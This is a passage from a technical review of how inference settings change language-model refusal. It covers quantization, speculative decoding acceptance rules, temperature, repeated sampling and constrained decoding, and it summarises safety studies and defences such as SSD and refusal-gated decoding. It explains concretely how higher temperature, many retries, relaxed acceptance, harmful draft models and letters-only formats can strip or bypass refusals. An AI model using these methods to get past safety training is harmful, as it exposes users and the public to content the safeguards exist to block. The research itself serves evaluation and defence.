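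The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from stale weights. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the engines.

The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. One inference engine used up-to-date weights rounded to 8 bits, and another kept the initial weights throughout. The numerical discrepancy from rounding stayed near 0.02 per token in log-probability, while the policy lag from the outdated weights grew by two orders of magnitude. Policy lag compounds because a biased update moves the trainer further from the old weights, which increases the bias of the next update.

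The best correction depended on the source of the error. Besides capped importance sampling, Li and colleagues tested score centering, which subtracts the average of s at each prefix. That average is zero when the training engine draws the tokens, because its probabilities always sum to one. When another engine draws them, the average is no longer zero, so without this correction training shifts the weights even when every token is equally good.

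| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit weights | Accuracy with stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

On-policy training started at 8.2% and reached 46.5%. The test had only 64 problems, so the small gaps in the middle column mean little, but the failures under stale weights are clear. Neither method corrects the prefixes. Li and colleagues derived the bias that remains after score centering, and the prefix term contributed most to predicting their measurements.

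### Does the mismatch cause collapse?

The most direct evidence comes from removing the numerical discrepancy. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine that shares its model code with the trainer and keeps the order of additions the same at every batch size, so the two compute exactly the same probabilities. When vLLM generated the replies for training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, the model's score on a held-out competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. When VeXact generated them, the score rose to 0.534.

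A second experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and GRPO, a common RL method that makes several updates from each batch of replies. Training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it eventually fell to about 0.4 or nearly zero, depending on which engine's probabilities the update used as its reference. The same pattern appeared with two more random seeds and with a Llama model. Capping token ratios and rejecting replies with a large total mismatch together came close to VeXact's results.

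In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree that the mismatch is mainly a numerical problem. Their run with Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low for much longer. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors grow. They propose keeping the initial learning rate for a while, then halving it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value.

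They time the halvings by reply length, which roughly tripled early in training. More errors can build up in a longer reply, and their bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, as in the worst case for imitation learning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump in length came near step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, while halving every 250 steps only delayed it. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs, based on two models from one family.

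The VeXact experiments are stronger evidence about the cause of the collapse because they remove the numerical discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues show that smaller updates also prevent collapse, but rounding could still have started it, since update size may determine how much damage a given discrepancy does.

The studies also conflict on whether the numerical discrepancy grows. Li and colleagues found it nearly constant over 40 steps, while Zhang and colleagues saw it rise sharply in a run with no stale weights. But Li and colleagues stopped well before the point where that run collapsed. The studies also used different measures, and Zhang and colleagues' adds up log-probabilities over the whole reply, so it can rise when replies get longer even if the error per token stays the same.

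The findings agree more on number formats. Developers usually train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but rounds coarsely. Some earlier work recommended FP16, which rounds more finely. But Zhang and colleagues' run collapsed in FP16 too, and Yu and colleagues measured 31.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE with FP16, the same as without any correction.

### Refusal under different serving conditions

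All four studies trained models on mathematics or number puzzles, and none measured refusal. No published study seems to have compared a model's refusals between its training engine and its serving engine. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that in the first ten steps of one mathematics run with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one the reward should have produced. Safety training could well have the same problem, which would make some penalized harmful tokens more likely, but this is untested.

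For a finished model, the log-odds formula suggests that rounding matters only when the odds of refusing are close to even. Suppose the two engines differ by ε = 1 on the first token, which changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. If the odds of refusing are 999 to one, the risk of complying rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If the odds are even, the risk rises from 50% to 73%. Yu and colleagues found differences this large for only 0.028% of sampled tokens in the ordinary model and 1.13% in the mixture-of-experts model.

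Greedy decoding is also sensitive to near-ties. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on mathematics and programming tasks in both BF16 and FP16, and the text differed for 49–100% of prompts. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the top two tokens were typically almost exactly tied where the texts diverged. One changed token can alter everything after it, but this does not necessarily change whether the model refuses.

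*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes refusal by sending the same prompts to three small models alone and in batches, with greedy decoding. Under automatic scoring, the label changed in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes toward refusal outnumbered changes toward compliance by 159 to 81. In a rerun of 55 sensitive cases, 22 labels changed with vLLM's standard kernels and none with kernels whose results do not depend on the batch. Batching therefore has a real but very small effect on refusal, at least in these models, caused by the rounding order.

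### Refusal after quantization

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. It introduces a much larger rounding error than a change of kernel, and because the weights themselves change, there is no reason to expect identical probabilities. The best-controlled study, Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies, using greedy decoding. In one test, the models received 562 harmful requests and continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each. In the other, they answered 400 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak without a fixed opening.

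The 8-bit copies changed the judged label on 3–10% of the harmful requests, but the changes roughly canceled out. Two of the 4-bit copies behaved differently from their originals, in opposite directions:

- Qwen2.5-3B continued the compliant openings into harmful content more often, at 24.2% against 18.0%. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.
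- Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer disguised harmful prompts, at 34.8% against 45.0%. It also refused more harmless prompts written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Six copies with shuffled or random errors produced an average change close to zero. Scaling the real error up increased each effect, and reversing its sign gave an estimate in the opposite direction. The pattern of the rounding errors therefore mattered as well as their size. With half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B complied 5.8 points less often, although the probabilities it gave to harmless text had hardly changed. A check of general text quality would probably miss this change in compliance.

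Kadadekar (2026) makes the same point on a larger scale in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which covers 51 combinations of six models and various formats. In nine of them, measured text quality held steady or improved while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. Judged refusal in the 8-bit copies again changed little, by at most 2.6 points.

Kadadekar and Kaya got opposite results for Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. Kadadekar measured a 20.9-point drop in refusal, while Kaya found that the model complied 5.2 points less often. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of the gap. Kaya's experiments also suggest that two 4-bit copies of one model can refuse differently because they contain different rounding errors. An operator would have to test the exact copy in use against the original.

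## Speculative decoding

A quantized copy of a model can refuse differently from the original because its probabilities have changed. Under the standard acceptance rule, speculative decoding provably does not change how often the target model refuses, even though a much smaller draft model proposes much of the reply and may have had little safety training. This guarantee no longer holds if an operator loosens the rule to gain speed.

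### The acceptance rule

At a given point in the reply, let p(x) be the target model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's, both after any adjustment for temperature or truncation. The draft model samples a token x from q. The procedure accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

and otherwise draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to one:

r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(v) − q(v))

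Replacements therefore come only from the tokens that the draft model proposes less often than the target model would.

Leviathan and colleagues prove that this works by adding up the two ways a token can enter the reply. The draft model proposes x and the procedure accepts it with probability

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Let β be the sum of these values over all tokens, which is the total probability of acceptance. A rejection then has probability 1 − β. The positive part of p(x) − q(x) equals p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and over all tokens this also sums to 1 − β. So x enters the reply as a replacement with probability

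(1 − β) · r(x) = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))

Adding the two results gives p(x), the target model's probability for x. The same argument applies at each later position, given the tokens already in place, so every complete reply has the same probability as it would under the target model alone.

Suppose the target model refuses with probability 0.9 and the draft model with only 0.3, and that each choice takes a single token:

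| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Draft model, q | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Proposed and accepted, min(p, q) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Added after a rejection | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The procedure accepts every refusal that the draft model proposes. It accepts a proposal to comply only one time in seven, since 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, and replaces each rejected proposal with a refusal. The output is therefore a refusal with probability 0.9. A draft model that refused 99% of the time would give the same result, so a safer draft model can't help either.

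The draft model does affect speed. In the example the procedure accepts only 40% of proposals. If a fraction α of proposals is acceptable on average and the draft model writes γ tokens at a time, each pass of the target model yields an expected

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With five drafted tokens this comes to about 1.7 at α = 0.4 and 3.7 at α = 0.8. Leviathan and colleagues measured values of α between 0.5 and 0.9 for draft models roughly a hundred times smaller than their targets. A harmful draft model would therefore slow refusals down without making them rarer.

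### Looser acceptance rules

The overlap between p and q limits how many tokens the strict rule can accept. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) describes all relaxed methods as attempts to lift this limit, but *DIVERSED* (2026) proves that rejecting fewer tokens than the strict rule does necessarily moves the output away from the target model's distribution.

Leviathan and colleagues also proposed a relaxed version, with a lenience factor l between 0 and 1. It multiplies q(x) by l before comparing it with p(x), so it accepts more draft tokens. A token's output probability can then be at most p(x)/l. On a translation task, the speedup rose from 2.5 times with the strict rule to 5 times with l = 0.1.

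For the two models in the table, l = 0.5 doubles the probability of complying from 0.1 to 0.2, the most that the cap allows. At l = 0.1, the procedure accepts everything the draft model proposes, so the output complies 70% of the time, the same rate as the draft model alone. The same setting does far less damage if the target model's probability of complying is only 0.001, because the cap is then 0.01. But the cap applies to each token separately, so the risk can add up over a long reply.

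*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) sorts looser rules into two categories, based on collaborative decoding, which combines models, and on truncation, which restricts the choice to an allowed set of tokens. The best-known truncation rule is typical acceptance, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, introduced. It accepts a proposed token if

p(x) > min(ε, δ · e^(−H))

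where H is the entropy of the target model's distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the tokens, and ε and δ are settings. The threshold falls when many continuations are plausible. The draft model's probability q(x) does not appear in the test at all.

An implementation from an older version of the inference engine vLLM, vLLM's *typical acceptance sampler*, shows what this can do to refusal. It accepts every proposal above the threshold and replaces a rejected one with the target model's most probable token. Cai and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.01 to 0.25. With δ set to the square root of ε, the threshold in the two-token example is simply ε:

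- If ε is below 0.1, the token that starts to comply always passes, and the output complies 70% of the time.
- If ε is above 0.1, that token never passes, and the output always refuses.

So typical acceptance can make a model less safe or safer than the target model, depending on whether the harmful token's probability is above or below the threshold. It should do little harm on prompts where the target model gives compliance a probability far below ε. On borderline prompts, the draft model could determine the output.

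The original Medusa design is somewhat less exposed. Instead of using a separate draft model, it adds small prediction heads to the target model that guess several tokens ahead. At each step it takes the first token greedily from the target model and applies the looser test only to the tokens after it. Cai and colleagues considered it "typically unnecessary to match the distribution of the original model", but they based this on the quality of answers to writing and roleplay questions, which does not measure refusal.

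The position in the reply where the output departs from the target model also matters. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) found that under relaxed rules the deviation is largest at the early token positions and grows with the acceptance rate. It also found that the loss in performance depends on how sensitive the task is to token choice at each position. Refusal, at least in models with shallow alignment, is most sensitive at the start of the reply, where the deviation is largest.

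These rules are still in use. Documentation for the serving framework Modular lists typical acceptance as an option, along with a setting that relaxes acceptance while a model is reasoning. An operator could turn on either one for speed without thinking of it as a safety decision.

Even the strict rule is exact only if the arithmetic has no rounding error. The target model scores several drafted tokens in one pass instead of one at a time, which can change the rounding, as a change of engine does. vLLM's guide, *Speculative Decoding*, describes the method as lossless only up to hardware precision.

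### A safety test at temperature zero

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether the guarantee holds in working software. The main experiment used vLLM with greedy decoding and paired three models with smaller draft models: Llama-3.2-3B with a 1B draft, Qwen2.5-3B with a 1.5B draft, and Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 0.5B draft.

Each pair answered 953 prompts. Of these, 100 were harmful requests from a set called AdvBench, 120 were jailbreak prompts, 198 tested for social bias and 50 for truthfulness. The other 485 were knowledge and science questions, included to check whether ability changed. The 16,783 core samples break down as follows:

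- 4,765 replies from the five models running alone
- 5,718 from the three pairs, under strict and under typical acceptance
- 6,300 from runs on 420 of the prompts with between 1 and 12 drafted tokens at a time

Under strict acceptance, 2,592 of 2,859 replies (90.66%) matched the target model's own reply byte for byte. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding. The automatic scoring rules gave only 10 of those a different safety label, which is 0.35% of all comparisons, or 0.7% excluding the knowledge and science questions. The refusal rate on AdvBench was the same with and without speculation in all three pairs, at 79% for the Llama pair and 97% and 98% for the Qwen pairs. Automatic scoring found a similar rate of label changes in Kadadekar's batching study, so speculative decoding seems to affect refusal about as little as batching does.

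Typical acceptance changed 2 to 4 labels out of 953 in each pair, in no consistent direction. This is limited evidence about typical acceptance because the test ran at temperature zero, where only the most probable token has any probability left. Typical acceptance then becomes greedy decoding, as Cai and colleagues point out. It is also unclear whether the test used Cai and colleagues' rule. Kadadekar selected typical acceptance through vLLM's "probabilistic" setting, but vLLM lists strict, probabilistic and synthetic acceptance, not typical acceptance.

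A test can miss a real difference because it is too small. Kadadekar therefore ran equivalence tests, which a comparison passes only if the data rule out a difference of 3 percentage points or more in either direction. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. In the other two, on knowledge and science questions, both scores were exactly equal at the top of the scale, where the usual formula for the margin of error does not work.

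Kadadekar tested the proof most directly by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model to prefer harmful replies. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft. When each was paired with the unchanged 3-billion-parameter target, the output was identical in all 4,006 samples. Using a draft with weights reduced to 4 bits also left every reply unchanged. Rounding errors in the arithmetic probably caused no differences here because the target scored the same number of tokens per pass with each draft.

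The proof predicts this result for greedy decoding, and Kadadekar presents it as a check on the software rather than a discovery. The check is still useful because a programming error or a shortcut in the acceptance code could have let the harmful draft through, and a comparison between two well-behaved models might not have revealed the fault.

Changing the number format had a far larger effect on the text. When Kadadekar repeated the runs in BF16 instead of FP16, only 39.9%, 36.2% and 52.7% of replies in the three pairs stayed identical. (The paper's abstract gives 36–53% as the share that changed, which conflicts with these figures.) Refusal on AdvBench fell by one point in the Llama pair and did not change in the Qwen pairs. The largest change in any safety score was 2.7 points, on the jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar also read 600 of the altered replies and found none that had switched between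 refusal and compliance.

The paper reports that all nine BF16 comparisons passed the equivalence test, but this can't be right for the 2.7-point change. Ruling out a 3-point difference after observing a 2.7-point one would take close to 8,000 paired prompts even in the most favorable case, and each pair had only 4,006 samples across all the tests. The safer reading is that the format changed 47% to 64% of the replies, depending on the pair, and shifted the safety scores by no more than a few points.

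### What the test leaves open

The evidence is weaker than the number of samples suggests. The follow-up experiments added 48,072 samples, but they reused the same prompts, and only 220 of those prompts were harmful requests or jailbreaks. Kadadekar estimates that the study could reliably detect a change of 7.4 to 8.3 points in a single pair, or about 4.3 points with several runs pooled. Both are larger than the 3-point equivalence margin. On AdvBench, the Qwen models add little evidence because they refused nearly every request with or without a draft model. The byte-for-byte matches are stronger evidence than the statistics, since two identical replies can't differ in safety.

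In one follow-up, a 70-billion-parameter Llama target model with an 8-billion-parameter draft model refused 83.9% of 700 AdvBench requests (100 prompts, each run seven times). Kadadekar did not run the large model without the draft model, so we can't tell whether speculative decoding changed that rate. The overall safety score varied by at most 0.36 points across different numbers of drafted tokens.

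All the tests used temperature zero and a single serving framework, vLLM 0.19. They left out tree variants such as EAGLE and Medusa, in which the target model checks several alternative continuations at once. The proof gives good reason to expect that strict acceptance at higher temperatures will have the same refusal rate as the target model at the same temperature, although a software error could still change that rate. There is no such reason for typical acceptance. Kadadekar looked for other published comparisons of safety with and without ordinary speculative decoding and found none, so the setting in which a harmful draft is most likely to influence the reply remains untested.

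### Letting a safer draft model influence the reply

The strict rule also preserves the target model's weaknesses, such as a tendency to continue harmful openings, no matter how safe the draft model is. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) deliberately give up the guarantee to change this. Their method, SSD, pairs a large model with a small one that has learned to break off after a harmful opening. Fine-tuning the small model for this takes much less compute than fine-tuning the large one.

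SSD scores each candidate token by

p(x) + a · (q(x) − p(x))

where p and q again belong to the large and the small model, and a sets how far the small model pulls the result. Suppose that after a harmful opening the large model breaks off with probability 0.1 and the small one with probability 0.9. At a = 0.3 the score for breaking off is 0.34, and at a = 0.8 it is 0.74. SSD picks the highest-scoring token, so in this example it stops only at the larger value.

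Using a large value for every prompt would damage ordinary answers, because the small model is much less capable. When Wang and colleagues tried a single fixed value, high values ruined the large model's performance on mathematics and low values did not make it safe. SSD therefore switches between two modes according to the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that the small model proposed and the combined distribution accepted. The two models mostly agree on harmless prompts, but on harmful ones the ratio falls because the small model starts to refuse while the large one continues to answer.

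1. SSD starts in a mode meant to keep answers useful. It considers tokens that both models rank highly, or the large model's own top tokens if its favorites are missing from that list, and uses a small a.
2. After every few tokens it recalculates the match ratio.
3. If the ratio is low, it switches to a safety mode. It then considers the top tokens of either model, so a refusal that the large model ranks very low can still win, and uses a larger a.

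The small model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested it with three larger models on 330 harmful requests, each followed by the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Another language model judged the replies. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the larger models themselves to recover from harmful openings. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Method | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
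|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No defense | 33.0% | 34.2% | 34.6% |
| | Fine-tuning the large model | 1.2% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| | SSD | 3.6% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | No defense | 25.2% | 32.4% | 27.9% |
| | SSD | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | No defense | 68.2% | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| | Fine-tuning the large model | 20.6% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| | SSD | 10.9% | 10.3% | 14.6% |

SSD nearly matched direct fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B and considerably outperformed it on Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training. SafeDecoding, an earlier method, hardly changed the success rates. It also mixes in a safer model, but only for the first few tokens, and that model has no special training for harmful openings. Mixing in a second model is therefore not enough, because that model must also be trained to recover and must still have influence after harmful text has appeared.

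SSD had moderate side effects. On XSTest, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.8% of harmless questions with SSD, 20.0% without it, and 29.6% after direct fine-tuning. Ratings of general answers fell by less than 4%. The drop was clearer in school mathematics, where Llama-2-13B's score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, although Wang and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as largely intact. SSD also kept some of the speed advantage of speculative decoding, taking 8% to 29% less time per token than the large model alone, with the largest reduction on the 13-billion-parameter model.

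Kadadekar used these results to check that the effect-size measure in the temperature-zero study responds to real changes in safety. The measure compares two rates on a scale where values below 0.2 count as trivial. It never exceeded 0.024 for refusal on AdvBench in the ordinary speculative runs, but ranged from 0.53 to 1.30 for SSD.

SSD requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues tested no target larger than 13 billion parameters. On Vicuna, SSD was slightly less effective than SafeDecoding and direct fine-tuning against three other kinds of jailbreak, possibly because TinyLlama writes in a different conversational style. SSD also depends entirely on the small model being the safer of the two. In the first example, the target refuses with probability 0.9 and the draft with probability 0.3. With those models and a = 0.8, the formula gives refusal a score of only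 0.42, so the system would comply.

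## Temperature, repeated samples and fixed answer formats

With the strict acceptance rule, speculative decoding has the same refusal rate as the target model alone at the same temperature. Changing the temperature can change that rate, because it shifts the odds of refusing rather than complying at every token. A format that allows only certain tokens can make refusal impossible.

### How temperature changes the odds

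Sampling at temperature T changes the odds between two tokens from r:1 to r^(1/T):1. Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens its reply with a refusal token with probability 0.99 and a complying token with probability 0.01. At T = 2, the odds of refusing fall from 99:1 to √99:1, or about 9.95:1, so the probability of complying rises to 1/10.95, or about 0.09.

The risk is greater if a user can ask again. If each reply complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n replies complies is

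1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the two tokens above, this gives:

| Decoding | One reply | Ten replies | A hundred replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| T = 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| T = 2 | 9% | 62% | over 99.9% |

A real vocabulary has a long tail of improbable tokens, and a higher temperature makes all of them more likely. If the refusal token starts at a probability of 0.99 and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, its probability drops to 0.24 at T = 2. Most of those other tokens would lead to nonsense rather than a harmful answer. If the operator keeps only the 20 most probable tokens, the refusal token's probability at T = 2 is 0.94, so the effect of the same temperature can vary greatly with the truncation rule.

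Greedy decoding also departs from the distribution that training shaped. Reinforcement learning rewards replies that the model samples, often at temperature 1. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that this training is no longer optimal when the finished model decodes in another way, such as by picking the best of several replies. Greedy decoding removes the 1% risk in the example above, but it would make a model that is slightly more likely to comply than to refuse comply every time.

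### Measured effects of temperature

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) showed in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that changing only the sampling settings could make safety-trained models produce many more harmful replies.

Later results vary between models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on 440 SORRY-Bench requests, using Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and versions of both fine-tuned on harmless instructions. The Llama-based models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. Even for Llama, the ranges across five training runs overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run might have concluded the opposite. Fine-tuning had weakened the refusals of most of these models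 before the test, so the results are weak evidence about models with intact safety training.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. The share of prompts whose five labels were not all the same rose from 7.8% under greedy decoding to 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet average compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some of the replies were too incoherent to count as compliance. The higher temperature may also have made the models refuse some requests they would have answered under greedy decoding, since flattening the probabilities can make a refusal more likely as well as less likely.

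Some of this instability occurs even without random sampling. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%. The replies probably varied because of rounding differences between batches. The judge also sometimes gave identical texts different labels. Across all temperatures, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable.

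Howard and colleagues measured the loss of refusals more directly. They gave 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts to seven models and recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. The models then responded to every prompt ten times at each of three temperatures. At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the replies to prompts refused under greedy decoding were still coherent refusals.

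The loss is larger when a user can pick from ten replies. The table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten replies was coherent and not a refusal.

| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
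| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Much of the risk is already present at temperature 1 (first column), and a test with greedy decoding would have missed it. Raising the temperature to 2.0 multiplies the rate by 1.5 to 5, depending on the model.

The risk also seems to be concentrated in a minority of prompts, with the model refusing the rest very reliably. At T = 1.0, about 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's single replies to refused prompts were no longer coherent refusals. Over ten tries, 17.2% of prompts produced at least one such reply. If every prompt carried the same 5.5% risk, about 43% would have done so.

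Not all of these replies are safety failures, because a reply that doesn't refuse can still be harmless, and the refused prompts include harmless questions that the models should have answered. Howard and colleagues also used truncation throughout. With its default settings, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 70.5% of replies at T = 1.5 and in nearly all of them at T = 2.0, so they gave it a truncation rule that adapts to how widely the probabilities are spread. They limited replies to 128 tokens and switched off reasoning, so longer answers remain untested.

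### Risks that appear only after many samples

Even at temperature 1, a model will give harmful replies to many requests it seems to refuse, if it is sampled enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT. For each request, they compared one greedy reply with 10,000 sampled replies to the same wording. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

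| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B do much better than either.

With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it labeled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, it would wrongly flag about 63% of requests. Olmo's result implies that the judge made this mistake on at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies, but it might mislabel another model's refusals more often. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also finds much higher attack success rates (ASR) after 100 repetitions of an unchanged prompt. It warns that some scoring methods count incoherent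 text as a success because it contains no refusal. This problem is probably worse at high temperatures.

Ten thousand samples per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper estimate. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

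This is the same importance-sampling correction that developers use to account for differences between training and inference engines. It matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a risk of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The number of samples a test needs depends on what it is meant to find. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that failure rates settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Larsen recommends one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperature and more at higher temperatures. These numbers are reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but they can't rule out rare failures, since 50 safe replies in a row are still compatible with a risk of nearly 6% per reply. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026)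 therefore assumes that only a limited number of extra samples is available and studies which of the prompts that passed a first, shallow test should get them.

The risk of a harmful reply also grows with the number of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) finds that the total risk over many different queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful reply. If a service receives a million harmful requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply, it will give about one such reply a day on average.

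### Refusal-gated decoding

Operators raise the temperature to get more varied text, for example in fiction, but a refusal gains nothing from variety. Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, therefore uses greedy decoding for refusals and high-temperature sampling for everything else:

1. The model starts a trial reply to the prompt with greedy decoding.
2. After each token, the program compares the trial with a list of refusal openings. A partial match such as "I" counts, because it could still become "I cannot".
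3. If the trial no longer matches any opening, the program throws it away and samples a new reply from the original prompt at high temperature.
4. If the trial still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The program returns the finished reply if it still matches at the end.

The list combines common refusal phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned from each model's own refusals. It works because the first few tokens usually show that a response is a refusal. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts, and 87 of those refusals began with the same four words.

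At T = 2.0, the method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The benefit was larger over ten tries, where the share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. Repeating a prompt no longer helps much in getting past a refusal, because the model returns nearly the same greedy refusal each time.

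When the model would answer a prompt, most trials end after a few tokens, and the program reuses the work of processing the prompt. Median response time for these prompts rose by only 2.2% to 4.3%, while generating a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. A variant that also uses the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt cut the increase to 0.5% or less.

Because the gate throws the trial away, it also leaves the high-temperature distribution unchanged for the prompts it releases for sampling. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model answered under greedy decoding went on to ordinary sampling. Two classifiers that screened prompts for harm preserved about as many refusals, but they sent far more answerable prompts to greedy decoding, as many as 77% on JailbreakBench.

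Most of the remaining failures occur when the list misses a refusal with unusual wording. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, and about a fifth of the replies sampled after those misses did not refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B, it missed 2.5%, but 40% of the resulting samples did not refuse. The gate also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, and it gives no protection when the greedy reply complies.

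### Excluding tokens from the reply

Programs that pass a model's output to other software often need it in a fixed format, such as a single letter or a data record. Constrained decoding enforces the format by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of α, each of them then gets

q(v) = p(v) / α

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion is large when the feasible mass, α, is small.

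Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and the model begins a refusal with probability 0.98. The four letters share the remaining 0.02, with 0.012 on A. If the decoder allows only letters, A's probability becomes 0.012/0.02 = 0.6 and refusal becomes impossible. The result would be the same if the refusal had started at 0.5 or 0.9999, provided the letters kept the same proportions. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantee of constrained decoding concerns "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". Changing the temperature leaves a likely refusal more probable than its alternatives, whereas a letters-only format removes the refusal regardless of its original probability.

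Excluding tokens one step at a time can also distort the choice between permitted answers. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the result generally differs from the model's distribution over complete replies that fit the format. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with "Yes" or "No". After "No" it stops half the time, but after "Yes" it stops only 1% of the time, because it nearly always adds a warning. About 2% of its one-word replies are then "Yes". But a decoder that permits only those two words and then forces the reply to end would produce "Yes" half the time, without the warning.

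### Multiple-choice questions

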